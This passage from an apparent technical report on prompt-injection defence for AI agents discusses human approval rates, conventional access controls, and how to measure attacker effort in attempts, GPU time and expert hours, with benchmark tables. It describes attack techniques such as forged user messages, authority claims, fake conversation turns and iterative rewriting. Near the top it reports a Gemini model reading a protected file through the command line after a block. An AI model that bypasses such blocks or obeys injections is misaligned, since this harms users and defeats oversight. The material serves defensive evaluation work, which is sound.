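The agent itself can help the attacker find a way around its limits. Google's coding tool Antigravity blocked access to a protected file, but its Gemini model found a way to read it from the command line. Willison observes that the best models have become very good at getting through firewalls when their instructions appear to come from a credible source. An attacker who is a layman in Common Criteria terms gains an expert's skill by hijacking a capable agent, so a sandbox has to withstand the agent's skill as well as the attacker's.

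Requiring human approval limits an agent less than one might expect. Willison reports a study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid software developers use its coding agent, Claude Code. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. Anthropic says its auto mode, in which an automatic check makes these decisions for the user, would have blocked 89%.

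Suppose injections get an agent to request a harmful action in 2% of attempts. If the person reviewing these requests approves 86.4% of them, 1.7% of attempts still succeed. If a check that misses 11% of them is used instead, 0.22% succeed. Both calculations assume that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the attack. This assumption favors the defender, because an attacker can write an injection to fool the reviewer too.

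People might review requests more carefully if an email assistant asks only before it writes to a new address. Developers in a long coding session see many requests and get used to agreeing. Meta also mentions the risk that a user will confirm a warning without reading it.

If the automatic check that replaces the person is itself a language model, the original problem returns. Early results are good. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to attack Claude Code and a competing product in 72 scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But if those attempts were spread evenly across the scenarios, the result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with attackers being able to break about 4% of similar scenarios. Willison wants more independent confirmation, and he doubts that auto mode could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks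 like a normal part of the job.

### Agents that need all three abilities

The other serious objection is that people want agents with the combination that the rules forbid. An email assistant is useful because it can read a stranger's message, look up the answer in the mailbox and reply. Meta concedes that some popular uses will be hard to fit within its rule, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose.

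OpenAI's experience suggests that many users won't accept the restrictions. In June 2026 it began offering ChatGPT users a Lockdown Mode that limits outgoing network requests. OpenAI says the mode stops the last step of a data theft but doesn't stop injections from reaching the model. Willison approves of it because the limit doesn't rely on another model's judgement. But OpenAI's head of security described it as a tool for people at higher risk, who would find the loss of functions worthwhile. As Willison points out, this implies that the default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

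A developer who releases an agent with all three abilities and no reliable check on its actions is relying on the model's resistance to attack, whether or not she has measured it. She still needs a requirement for how much attacker effort that agent must withstand, and the advice to limit permissions doesn't provide one.

### What conventional controls do better

Defenders of limits can admit all this and still prefer them, because faults in conventional controls are easier to find and remove. Salesforce corrected its list of domains, and Anthropic stopped its web tool from following links on pages it had opened. Once a developer closes such a route, no rewording of the injection reopens it. By contrast, when OpenAI trained against one new type of direct injection, those attacks only worked less often.

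Limits on an agent are also easier to evaluate than the model itself. Evaluators can read an interpreter's code or list every destination an agent may contact, but nobody can inspect a model's weights to find which malicious instructions it will obey. French certifiers already accept access control as a function they know how to test.

A developer can often have a program check something that the model judges badly. In the Sonnet 4.6 experiment, for example, the attacker most often forged a message from the user. A program could search the user's sent mail for the message. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise tells security teams to verify who an agent is acting for, because a valid credential doesn't show which actions somebody has authorised.

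Such checks also connect the impossibility argument to attacker effort. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian let their model leave out situations that an attacker lacks the tools, access or money to create. If a refund approval must carry a digital signature, the attacker has to steal the signing key or trick somebody into using it, rather than just write that the head of department agreed. The effort requirement then applies to how well the company protects the key, which security evaluators have decades of experience judging.

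The reply is strong, but the cases Willison collected are a reason not to rely on it too heavily. A known type of fault is easier to fix than to avoid. Developers understand outgoing connections well, yet they have repeatedly left gaps in them, including in products released in 2026.

For that reason, keeping a credential away from the agent is safer than guarding it with a filter or an approval button. Willison recommends giving coding agents only credentials for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief gains little. If the agent must publish releases, the developer can leave the publishing credential with a separate program that accepts only builds a maintainer has signed. An attacker who hijacks the agent then has to defeat that program or obtain a maintainer's signature, and the developer can set and test an effort requirement for each.

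## Comparing time, skill, queries and compute

Testers need a way to measure effort before they can check an agent against an effort requirement. They can count attempts, processor time or hours of skilled work, but an attack that takes little effort by one measure can take a lot by another.

### Attempts and processor time

Attempts are easy to count, but some take much more effort than others. Damianakis and Psounis measured the difference by comparing their attacker, AutoPI, with three published by other researchers. AutoPI can rewrite one stock injection hundreds of times, or try 132 ways of building an injection and then rework the ones that fail. Qwen3.6-35B, an open model with no special training, writes the injections. PIMiner practises on a target beforehand to build a library of attack strategies, which it uses in every attempt. Climbing the Hill (CtH) is a language model trained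 to attack a series of increasingly resistant targets. The table below omits the third published attacker, AutoDojo, because it doesn't support the largest part of the AgentDojo benchmark.

Damianakis and Psounis estimated processor time by counting the tokens (word fragments) that all the models generated during an attempt and assuming that a graphics processor (GPU) produces 800 a second. An attempt takes about 0.6 GPU-seconds with AutoPI, 1.8 with CtH and 14 with PIMiner, whose attacking model generates about ten thousand tokens per attempt. One PIMiner attempt therefore uses as much GPU time as 24 AutoPI attempts.

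In the main comparison, each attacker could use 51 GPU-hours on AgentDojo's 949 scenarios, with any training counted toward that limit. The target was always Qwen3.6-35B. The AutoPI figures are for rewriting the stock injection, which used only three quarters of those hours.

| Attacker | GPU-hours of training | GPU-seconds per attempt, without training | Scenarios broken on the first attempt | Attempts per scenario at equal compute | Scenarios broken at equal compute |
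|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI | 0 | 0.6 | 10.4% | 601 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 2 | 14.4 | 31.9% | 32 | 57.3% |
| CtH | 78 (estimate) | 1.8 | 42.6% | 41 | 84.1% |

On the first attempt, PIMiner broke three times as many scenarios as AutoPI. With equal compute, AutoPI broke more, because the budget allowed it up to 601 attempts per scenario and PIMiner only 32. A developer should count attempts if the provider blocks people who keep trying, and compute if attackers can run the agent privately. CtH came first by both measures, although its equal-compute rank depends on how one counts the compute used to train it.

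Researchers also disagree about what an attempt is. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports that an automated attack broke 30% of its scenarios against GPT-5 within four attempts. Each attempt was a complete search that tried many injections and took about 2.4 hours on average. The result would be far more alarming if each attempt were a single email.

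The stated limit can also be higher than the number of attempts made. When Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI on the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the limit was 529 attempts. But the model that wrote the injections declined some of the goals, and 24% of first-pass attempts produced nothing usable. The scenarios that survived received 378 attempts on average.

Compute is no easier to measure. AutoPI took an estimated 51 GPU-hours on AgentDojo, based on token counts, to try all 132 ways of building an injection and rework the failures. The GPUs were assigned to that run for about 96 hours but were mostly idle towards the end. Another team could reproduce the token count more easily than either number of hours, provided it used the same models.

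More compute doesn't necessarily make an attack stronger either. Hofer and colleagues compared TAP, one of the programs DeepMind used on Gemini, with GCG, a gradient attack that needs the target's weights. Against the small open model Qwen3-4B, a GCG search took about 1.5 hours on one GPU, and its injections succeeded in 23.0% of attempts. A TAP search took about 0.6 hours and reached 44.6%. On two parts of the benchmark, GCG did at least as well when the researchers replaced its calculated changes in wording with random ones, so the attacker had gained nothing from access to the model's weights. A limit of ten GPU-hours therefore gives little indication of an attack's strength unless the rule also names the method.

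### Who pays for the training?

With a trained attack model, much of the work happens before the attack begins. In *PISmith*, Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained an attack model on 100 examples from a single dataset and then used it on 13 benchmarks. They point out that attackers that search for an injection have to repeat the search for every new task. Training therefore takes a lot of effort per attack for someone who wants to break one agent once, and much less for someone who attacks thousands.

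The makers of CtH have not reported what their training cost, and they did some of it against paid commercial models. Damianakis and Psounis repeated one of its three stages on their own machines. It took 13 hours on two GPUs, or 26 GPU-hours, so they estimate 78 for all three and treat this as a lower bound. They then spread the 78 hours over the roughly 99,000 attempts that CtH made in their tests. For an attacker who makes *N* attempts in total,

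GPU-seconds per attempt = 1.8 + 280,800/N

which gives about 4.6 for their tests, 283 for an attacker who makes only 1,000 attempts, and 2.1 for one who makes a million.

The comparison depends heavily on *N*, the number of attempts per scenario, and the *N* that fits the budget depends on how much training time is counted. At 41 attempts per scenario, CtH broke 84.1% of the scenarios, and its roughly 39,000 attempts on AgentDojo account for about 31 of the 78 hours. If training time were not counted, CtH could make 100 attempts per scenario within the same budget, at which it broke 87.4%. If all its training counted against the 51 hours, it couldn't make a single attempt.

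For most attackers, training effort should probably count as zero, because anyone can download the trained CtH model. Training effort shows how much work it took to create the model, not how much the next person must do. A test report should therefore list preparation separately instead of averaging it into the effort per attempt.

### Hours of expert work

Hours of work include reading about the target, thinking of a new approach and writing a search program, which counts of attempts and GPU-seconds leave out. The best-known figures come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the safeguards of leading models, and are for jailbreaks rather than injections.

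The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2025, compares two models released six months apart. Experts needed about 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the later model as in the earlier one. In a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI's Xander Davies (2025) said the time rose from 10 minutes to seven hours. AISI still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

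The time an attack takes depends heavily on what the attacker wants and whose model she attacks. Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Some providers' latest models took his team about 30 minutes, and others about five hours. An email assistant may resist a request to forward private messages for much longer than a request to archive one, so a single number of hours for the whole agent would hide such differences.

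Seven hours is a real improvement on 10 minutes, but it is still less than one working day, and the Common Criteria table scores both as zero for time. The hypothetical 40-hour rule for the email assistant would require nearly six times as much work as the seven-hour jailbreak took.

Search time is also a very imprecise measurement because it depends on luck. Suppose each figure came from one search with a constant chance of success per hour. A seven-hour search would then be compatible, at 95% confidence, with an average search time of anywhere from about two hours to 277. The difference between the two models would be barely convincing, since luck alone could produce a 39-fold gap and the observed gap is 42-fold. A developer who wants to claim that an agent withstands 40 hours of expert work should therefore have several teams try independently, and report the hours of the teams that failed,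 because leaving them out would make the average look too low.

### When a model writes the attacks

Hours are comparable only if the people working them have similar skills and tools, and software is changing how much a person can do in an hour. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) say that testers typically spend weeks assembling attacks, variations on them and programs to score the results. The security company Dreadnode makes an AI agent that does this work for people testing other AI systems. The operator describes a goal in ordinary language, and the agent chooses from more than 45 attack methods and 450 ways of altering a prompt, runs the attacks and writes up the results.

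In one test, a single operator ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours without writing any code. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* reports that the attacks covered 68 harmful goals, about ten per goal, with an 85% success rate.

This saves an impressive amount of labour, but it isn't many attempts. When Damianakis and Psounis attacked Claude Haiku 5.5, AutoPI made about 100 attempts a minute on two GPUs, so 674 attempts would have taken about seven minutes. PIMiner made about two a minute on the same hardware and would have needed more than five hours. Three hours of an operator's time can therefore mean very different amounts of testing.

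The test also has several limits:

- The attacks were jailbreaks, so the result doesn't show how quickly one person could find injections against an agent.
- Llama Scout is a mid-size open model from April 2025, and success against it says little about current leading models.
- The three hours covered only a small part of what the tool can do. A full assessment takes days.
- Dreadnode hasn't formally compared the agent with human experts. Dheekonda told Help Net Security that skilled people are still better at new kinds of attack and at long, context-dependent deception.

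Results from a single operator also can't show how much skill the work requires. Dheekonda helped create two well-known testing tools, Counterfit and PyRIT, and his company's agent might be less productive when a beginner uses it. To find out, Dreadnode could give the same goals to experts and beginners and compare their results after three hours.

If beginners did as well as experts because the software supplied most of the expert knowledge, the operator would no longer need to meet the Common Criteria definition of an expert. An evaluator who scored only the operator's expertise might then give 0 points to an attack that used to earn 6. That score would be right if any criminal could get the same software, but too low if only the laboratory had it.

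The skill of the attacking software can matter a great deal. Hofer and colleagues ran TAP twice with the same settings, except that GPT-5-mini wrote the injections in one run and the stronger GPT-5 wrote them in the other. The table gives success rates per attempt.

| Target | Kind of injection | GPT-5-mini as attacker | GPT-5 as attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Written for one task | 36.6% | 44.6% |
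| Qwen3-4B | Meant to work on many tasks | 10.7% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 | Written for one task | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5 | Meant to work on many tasks | 0.4% | 4.7% |

The stronger model helped most with injections meant to work across many tasks, and it raised their success rate against GPT-5 nearly twelvefold. An outsider who emails strangers needs such an injection because she rarely knows what they will ask their assistants to do. A tester who writes attacks with a weak model could therefore badly underestimate this kind of attacker, even after thousands of attempts.

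Attacking models may also refuse to help. In one of Hofer and colleagues' tests, about 47% of the outcomes with GPT-5-mini were empty injections or refusals. The figure fell to 23% after they changed the model's instructions. Dreadnode had the same problem with its own agent and used the Chinese model Kimi 2.5 to attack Llama Scout. A criminal can also switch models, so a test whose attacker often refuses will overstate the agent's resistance.

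A model is in one respect a better unit of skill than a person, because two laboratories can run the same version of an open model with the same instructions but cannot each hire the same expert in the same state of knowledge. Damianakis and Psounis used one open model for all of AutoPI's attacks partly for this reason. With a commercial model, the comparison can be repeated only until the provider changes or withdraws the model.

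### Attempts that the defender can see

A tester also learns more from 500 attempts than an outsider would. AutoPI gets a verdict and a transcript after each attempt, while someone who emails a stranger's assistant usually learns nothing unless the assistant sends back the private messages.

Dziemian and colleagues describe a three-week public competition in which 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models. The attackers had similarly favorable conditions. They could read the whole conversation up to the point where their text appeared, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. They saw the agent's response after each attempt and could revise the attack as often as they liked before submitting it for judging.

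Participants submitted only 67,634 of their attempts, so the 8,648 successes were 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Neither rate shows how often an outsider with one unobserved try would succeed. The organisers asked providers to switch off the filters that normally surround their models, so the competition could not measure how often an attacker would be noticed.

A simple calculation shows why detection matters. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, each failure leads to a block with probability *d*, and the attacker continues until one or the other happens. If the attempts are independent,

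P(success before a block) = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

Suppose an attacker succeeds in 1% of attempts and the provider detects 10% of failed ones. She has about a 9% chance of succeeding before she is caught. If the provider never notices failures, she will eventually succeed. An attempt on the live target can therefore be much riskier for her than the same attempt in private, even though both use the same processor time.

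### Practising on one model to attack another

An attacker can avoid most of that risk by developing her injection on a different model. Dziemian and colleagues tested this by rerunning 2,679 successful attacks from the competition on all 13 models and two others. In their curated set, the 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked in 44% to 81% of cases on the other models. Attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked in no cases on Opus 4.5 and in 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

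During the competition, about one attempt in 100 succeeded against Sonnet 4.5. With an attack that had already broken Opus 4.5, the rate was at least 44%, so an attacker would need two or three tries on average. If each failure again carried a 10% risk of a block, her chance of succeeding before being blocked would rise from about 9% to 89%. She might have needed 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 to find the attack, in which case she would have saved no effort overall. But the provider of the Sonnet agent would see only the few attempts made on Sonnet.

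These figures probably overstate how well an attacker would do. Each attack ran in the scenario it was written for, so an attacker would need to know a good deal about the victim's agent to match these results. Participants could also adapt attacks that had worked on one model for use on another, which makes transfer look easier than it would if the attacks were unrelated. The sample is also small, at 44 attacks.

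Hofer and colleagues found much weaker transfer, but they developed their injections on a weak model, Qwen3-4B, using GCG, and then tried them on larger models. The injections succeeded in 25% to 36% of attempts on Qwen3-32B, which is from the same family. The rate was below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at most 7.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash. This agrees with the competition, where attacks on weak models seldom worked on strong ones.

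An agent built on a less robust model is therefore exposed to attacks developed on a more robust one. Testers who start from nothing and stay within 500 attempts won't reproduce that threat. They should start with attacks that have already broken the most robust models they can access, and count attempts on the agent separately from earlier practice. Transferred attacks are less of a problem if the developer uses the most robust model available, but an attacker who can rent the same model can still practise on it directly.

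An attacker's work on one scenario can also carry over to others. One participant in the competition produced 63 successful attacks that differed only slightly and worked across 21 scenarios and nine models. The first may have taken many attempts, but the later ones needed little more than changing a few words. A limit of 500 attempts per scenario therefore overstates the work of an attacker who reuses a template, because that attacker doesn't start each search from scratch.

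### What a test report has to state

Processor time and wages can both be expressed in money, though this may not fully solve the problem of comparing them. If a GPU-hour costs $3 and an expert charges $200 an hour (both prices are invented), CtH's training costs $234 and a seven-hour search by the expert costs $1,400. A developer needs such figures to compare an attack's cost with what a criminal could gain from it.

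However, money is a poor measure for repeating a test. The competition's $40,000 prize pool works out at less than $5 per successful attack, mainly because hundreds of people worked for a chance to win. A laboratory that spent $40,000 on salaries instead would get a very different test. Damianakis and Psounis didn't set equal budgets for the attacks on Claude Haiku 5.5, because their cost figures left out what they paid the model's provider.

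No single unit is enough to describe attacker effort, but a short list of quantities is enough for another team to repeat the test. Both tests need the same target, safeguards and definition of success. The report also has to state the following quantities, shown for AutoPI's rewriting run on AgentDojo.

| Quantity | AutoPI's rewriting run |
|---|---|
| Attempts on the target, both the limit and the number made | Up to 601 per scenario; about 229,000 in all |
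| Earlier practice, and attacks carried over from it | No training; started from the benchmark's stock injection |
| What the attacker learned after each attempt | Whether it succeeded, and a transcript |
| Models that wrote the attacks, and tokens generated | Qwen3.6-35B; about 500 tokens per attempt, including the target's |
| Hours of human work, and the people's experience | Not stated |

If any of these is missing, a second team could follow the report and still mount a much weaker attack. A team told only about the 601 attempts, for example, might replay injections without reading the transcripts. The number of people also matters, because 40 hours from one specialist is a different test from one hour each from 40 strangers.

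Human work is the hardest to record because much of it happens before anyone thinks of it as part of a test. For example, someone had to design AutoPI and write about 2,100 lines of core code. A team that downloads the program can repeat the attack without that work, but the hours are needed to judge how hard the attack was to invent. Testers should therefore record time spent building tools separately from time spent using them, much as smartcard evaluators separate finding an attack from repeating it.

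## What passing at one budget says about larger budgets and later attackers

A developer with a repeatable test result still needs to know what it means for attackers the test didn't include, such as someone who makes 5,000 attempts instead of 500, or someone who uses a method published a year after release.

### Different agents with the same average

The formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^k, assumes that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that no attempt affects the next. Suppose single attempts on an agent succeed 0.5% of the time. If all its scenarios are equally weak, the share that an attacker breaks within 100 attempts is

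1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

Another agent with the same average might have *p* = 10% in 5% of its scenarios and *p* = 0 in the rest. A hundred attempts break practically all the weak scenarios and none of the others, so the attacker succeeds in about 5% of all scenarios. After 1,000 attempts, the attacker has broken 99% of the evenly weak agent's scenarios but still only 5% of this agent's.

An uneven spread across scenarios lowers the figure because 1 − (1 − p)^k rises more slowly as *p* grows. Applying the formula to an average rate therefore gives an upper limit for an attacker who keeps trying without learning. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 fit this. If all scenarios had been alike, its 4.7% at one attempt would have grown to 38% at ten and 99% at a hundred, but the reported rates were 33.6% and 63%. The formula was roughly right at ten attempts, so checking it there would not have revealed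 the large error at a hundred.

A second measurement at a small budget doesn't help much in predicting results at larger ones. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.8 was 0.5% at one attempt and 5.5% at 15. If those are shares of scenarios, both invented agents below match them.

| Attempts per scenario | Agent A: *p* = 4.6% in 10.9% of scenarios, 0 in the rest | Agent B: *p* = 10% in 2.8% of scenarios, 0.23% in the rest |
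|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 15 | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| 200 | 10.9% | 38.7% |
| 1,000 | 10.9% | 90.3% |

Nobody could tell the two agents apart from the published pair of figures, but a tester could by running a sample of scenarios for much longer. With 200 attempts at each of 50 scenarios, she should succeed in about five scenarios against agent A and about 19 against agent B.

### When no attack succeeds

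A tester who makes 300 independent attempts and never succeeds can't conclude that *p* is zero. If *p* were 1%, she would still see no success about 5% of the time, because 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. For *n* attempts without a success, the highest rate compatible with the result at 95% confidence solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A 1% limit per attempt still allows an attacker a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

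The rule also shows how large a test has to be. The hypothetical requirement for the email assistant allowed an attacker to break at most 2% of scenarios within 500 attempts each. The number of scenarios matters most here, because testers learn little about one scenario from 500 attempts on another. To support the 2% limit at 95% confidence, they would need 149 scenarios with none broken, or 236 with one broken, chosen at random from the situations the assistant will face. Dziemian and colleagues' competition had only 41 scenarios, so even a perfect score would not show that an assistant meets the requirement.

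The rule's main assumption fails when an attacker learns, because her later attempts are more likely to succeed than her earlier ones. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, by the cloud computing company Lambda, describes a simple case from a competition Lambda helped run, in which 22 teams built attacking and defending agents on the same open model. In an early scenario, the defender had to keep a salary range secret, and attackers found it by repeatedly halving the possibilities. If a secret has 1,000 possible values, an attacker has a 1% chance of finding it with ten blind guesses, but is certain to find it in ten if she is told "higher" or "lower" after each guess. The organisers dropped the scenario because it measured persistence more than ability.

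Attacks on agents improve in a less orderly way, but the effect can be as large. In *IterInject*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried 248 fixed injections from the InjecAgent benchmark on Z.AI's model GLM-5.1. None worked, which by the rule of three puts the success rate below about 1.2%. They then started from better injections and had a language model rewrite each failed one using a diagnosis of why it had failed. This succeeded in 33% of the same 248 cases. On Qwen3.5-27B, the success rate rose from 3.6% to 64.5%, with an average of fewer than three rewrites per case.

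The 1.2% limit was correct for further injections like those in the benchmark, but it didn't cover improved ones. In the Qwen cases where the attacker wanted a directly harmful action, the fixed injections never worked. Rewriting alone raised the success rate to 18%, better starting texts alone raised it to 24%, and the two together raised it to 67%.

Even if an attack fails 99 times, that is poor evidence that a slightly reworded version would also fail. In Lambda's competition, about 9% of the successful attacks had an almost identical version that failed, and sometimes the two differed by a single word.

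### Where measured curves flatten

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (January 2025), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests on an agent that ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI took five attacker goals, from sending a harmless email to running a malicious script, and tried each attack 25 times. With repeated attempts, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The attacks stayed the same between attempts, so the increase came from randomness in the model's output.

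With a 57% chance of success on every attempt, practically all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. A fifth did not, so their chance must have been much lower. The model tested is long out of date, but newer tests with far larger budgets show the same pattern.

Damianakis and Psounis's comparison of attackers on AgentDojo provides the most complete measurements. AutoPI starts with the stock injection, then either rewrites it or works through other ways of building one.

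| Attacker | Qwen3.6-35B: scenarios broken at the first attempt | Qwen3.6-35B: scenarios broken later | Claude Haiku 5.5: scenarios broken, out of 97 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, rewriting | 10.4% | 67.0% at 529; 68.2% at 601 | 6 at 601 |
| AutoPI, sweeping | 10.4% | 24.4% at 133; 42.9% at 529 | 5 at 133; 6 at 529 |
| PIMiner | 31.9% | 57.3% at 32; 65.4% at 100 | 5 at 50 to 200 |
| CtH | 42.6% | 84.1% at 41; 87.4% at 100 | 5 at 100 |

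The formula also fails badly here. Starting from 10.4%, it predicts that an attacker will break 67% of the Qwen scenarios by the tenth attempt, but AutoPI's rewriting needed 529 attempts to reach that share.

By then AutoPI's curve was nearly flat, and the last 72 attempts added only 1.2 percentage points, or about 11 scenarios. AutoPI had run out of effective rewrites, but Qwen still had many weaknesses, and CtH broke 87.4% of the scenarios with a sixth of the attempts. A developer who saw only AutoPI's curve might wrongly conclude that attackers could break no more than about 70%.

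PIMiner's results on the 41 competition scenarios were similarly misleading. It broke 16 and made no further progress after attempt 44. AutoPI's sweep broke only 14, but two of these were scenarios that neither PIMiner nor CtH had broken.

A curve can also flatten because the model cannot do what the attacker wants. Damianakis and Psounis checked for this by giving Qwen each attacker's goal 50 times as if it were the user's own request. If the model never completes the task even then, an injection is unlikely to succeed. A tester who skips this check may mistake inability for resistance, and a more capable successor could lose that protection even if it is no more likely to follow injected instructions.

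Haiku's curve, by contrast, started low and hardly rose. Even AutoPI's two strategies together broke only seven scenarios, three more than the stock injection alone. The agreement between attackers is better evidence of real resistance than one flat curve, because the trained attackers had broken most of the Qwen scenarios.

It is not conclusive, though, because AutoPI and PIMiner wrote their injections with the same mid-sized open model, and CtH uses a smaller one. Hofer and colleagues found that a stronger attacking model could raise the success rate against GPT-5 nearly twelvefold. Haiku's result therefore helps predict how it would fare against more attempts by attackers of this strength, but it is much weaker evidence about an attacker who can use a leading model.

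*Adaptive Adversaries*, a paper by Jain, Hartmann and Li for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, tested three leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model, as both attackers and defenders in 21 scenarios. The attacker saw the defender's earlier replies and could change its approach for up to 15 rounds, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds. Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% to 1% of runs. Within 15 rounds, they succeeded in 8.3% to 19.0%, depending on the defender.

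Repeated attempts alone could account for much of the increase. Fifteen independent attempts with a 1% chance each would succeed at least once 14% of the time, and a rate of 19.0% requires only 1.4% per round. Learning probably contributed too, because differences between scenarios would otherwise have held the total down, but these figures aren't enough to determine how much. With only one attempt per scenario, all three models would have looked nearly perfect.

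Jain and colleagues pooled the attacks from all three models and got up to 2.4 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best single attacker had found. A developer who wants to know whether a flat curve is due to the agent or the attacker should therefore test with a second attacker that works differently. If the second attacker finds no new successful attacks, the prediction for larger budgets becomes more credible.

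### Why more of the same attempts may not help

An attacker with a large budget can still leave whole kinds of attack untried. Damianakis and Psounis cite an example from Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4. An adaptive attacker with 150 attempts failed in 60% of tool-use scenarios against an earlier model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. When the testers restricted the attacker to one technique, faking a turn in the conversation, it failed in only 36%.

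An attacker who can use any technique can in principle do everything the restricted one does. The general search evidently spent too little of its effort on the technique that worked best. If a developer measures how often the agent survives each technique, then

lowest survival rate among the techniques tested ≥ lowest survival rate among all techniques

so leaving one out can only make the agent look stronger. (The newer model may do better. thezvi, in *Gemini 4 Argon*, calls its resistance to injection world class, but complains that Google switched between two older models to get favourable comparisons.)

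A search can even have a higher success rate while finding fewer vulnerabilities. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of ASPIRE, another automated attack system, in which a search that only refined attacks that already worked succeeded more often than one that only explored new attacks (45.5% against 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 against 81). A developer who chose the first search for its higher success rate would have missed most of the vulnerabilities.

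Their own results show the same trade-off. They classified successful injections using a published list of 34 injection techniques. Each AutoPI strategy had up to 529 attempts per scenario on Qwen.

| AutoPI strategy | Scenarios broken | Techniques that worked by attempt 100 | Techniques that worked by attempt 529 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the stock injection | 67.0% | 20 | 20 |
| Sweeping through the list | 42.9% | 24 | 31 |

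Rewriting stopped finding new techniques long before the number of scenarios it broke levelled off. CtH broke more scenarios than either strategy, but its successful attacks covered 21 techniques, and over 99% of those attacks included a claim of authority. A model trained to distrust such claims might do very well against CtH and still be vulnerable to the other techniques.

Counting techniques is an imperfect measure. Damianakis and Psounis wrote both the list and the program that works through it, which favours AutoPI, and no list can include techniques that nobody has thought of yet. Attackers with more successes also have more chances to cover a technique. When the attackers were compared at 98 successes each, AutoPI's sweep still covered the most techniques, but its lead over PIMiner shrank to 2.5 (22.9 against 20.4).

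The competition that Lambda describes suggests why techniques matter more than topics. Together, four kinds of argument accounted for 46% of its 1,433 successful attacks and worked in 14 of the 21 scenarios. Three different kinds worked in one email-sorting scenario. If testers had made a thousand more attempts with only one of those kinds, they would have left the other two untested, even if they seemed to have covered email thoroughly.

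### Training on many copies of one attack

Developers usually train a model on the attacks that succeeded and then test it again. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, examined whether a larger collection of attacks produces a more robust model. They ran two attack programs, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on two small open models and collected every successful injection. They also ran their own program, which earned an extra reward for successful attacks that the techniques it had already found couldn't explain.

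They then trained each model on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker. Imitation trains the model to repeat what it did when no injection was present. After training, they attacked the models in 40 AgentDojo scenarios with three methods that the training hadn't included. The table shows the highest success rate among the three methods, as a share of scenarios.

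| Model and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith broke 69% of the training tasks and collected 7,132 injections, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and collected 4,282. Yet PISmith's collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four rows. He and colleagues suspect it mostly contained the same few techniques in new wording. By their measure, neither program's collection became much better at explaining unfamiliar attacks after early training.

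The comparison between RL-Hammer and PISmith is less firm than "three out of four" suggests. With 40 scenarios, 47.5% against 27.5% means 19 scenarios against 11, and the other rows each differ by only one or two. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* also reports that the team chose scenarios that simple attacks had already broken on the unprotected Qwen model, so the rates describe known weak spots. PIPETTE's collection did better in every row, but it was also the largest, so variety may not explain the whole gain.

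He and colleagues also developed a fuller training method and tested it on three models with two search programs. TAP had up to 250 attempts per scenario, and a genetic search, which creates new injections from earlier ones, had 248. Attacks on the trained models succeeded in 0% to 10% of scenarios.

Before training, TAP broke 50.0% of scenarios on the open model GPT-OSS-20B, while the genetic search broke 92.5% with almost the same number of attempts. A certificate of resistance to "250 attempts" would therefore mean something quite different depending on which program made the attempts.

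The retest after training, which needs a different attacker anyway, should therefore report the attack program and the techniques it used as well as the number of attempts.

### Changes that should trigger a new test

A three-year certificate for a single version, like France's CSPN, can work for a network device that its maker seldom changes. But an agent's behaviour depends on its model, tools and prompt, which its developer may change every few weeks.

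A new model should get a full test, even if it scores better on the old attacks. When CAISI tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for that model on one set of office tasks, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time on different tasks. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat environments, so a real attacker wouldn't have needed to know much about the deployment.

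Replacing a model with one that has a similar average attack success rate can also make an agent easier to attack on some tasks. In Jain and colleagues' tests, attackers succeeded at similar overall rates against Claude Opus 4.6 (8.3%) and GPT-5.4 (11.1%), but in one scenario they beat Opus 60% of the time and GPT-5.4 only 7%. A developer whose agent mainly performs that task would be seriously mistaken to rely on the average. Across the 21 scenarios, the models' rankings agreed only weakly (0.21, where 1 means identical rankings).

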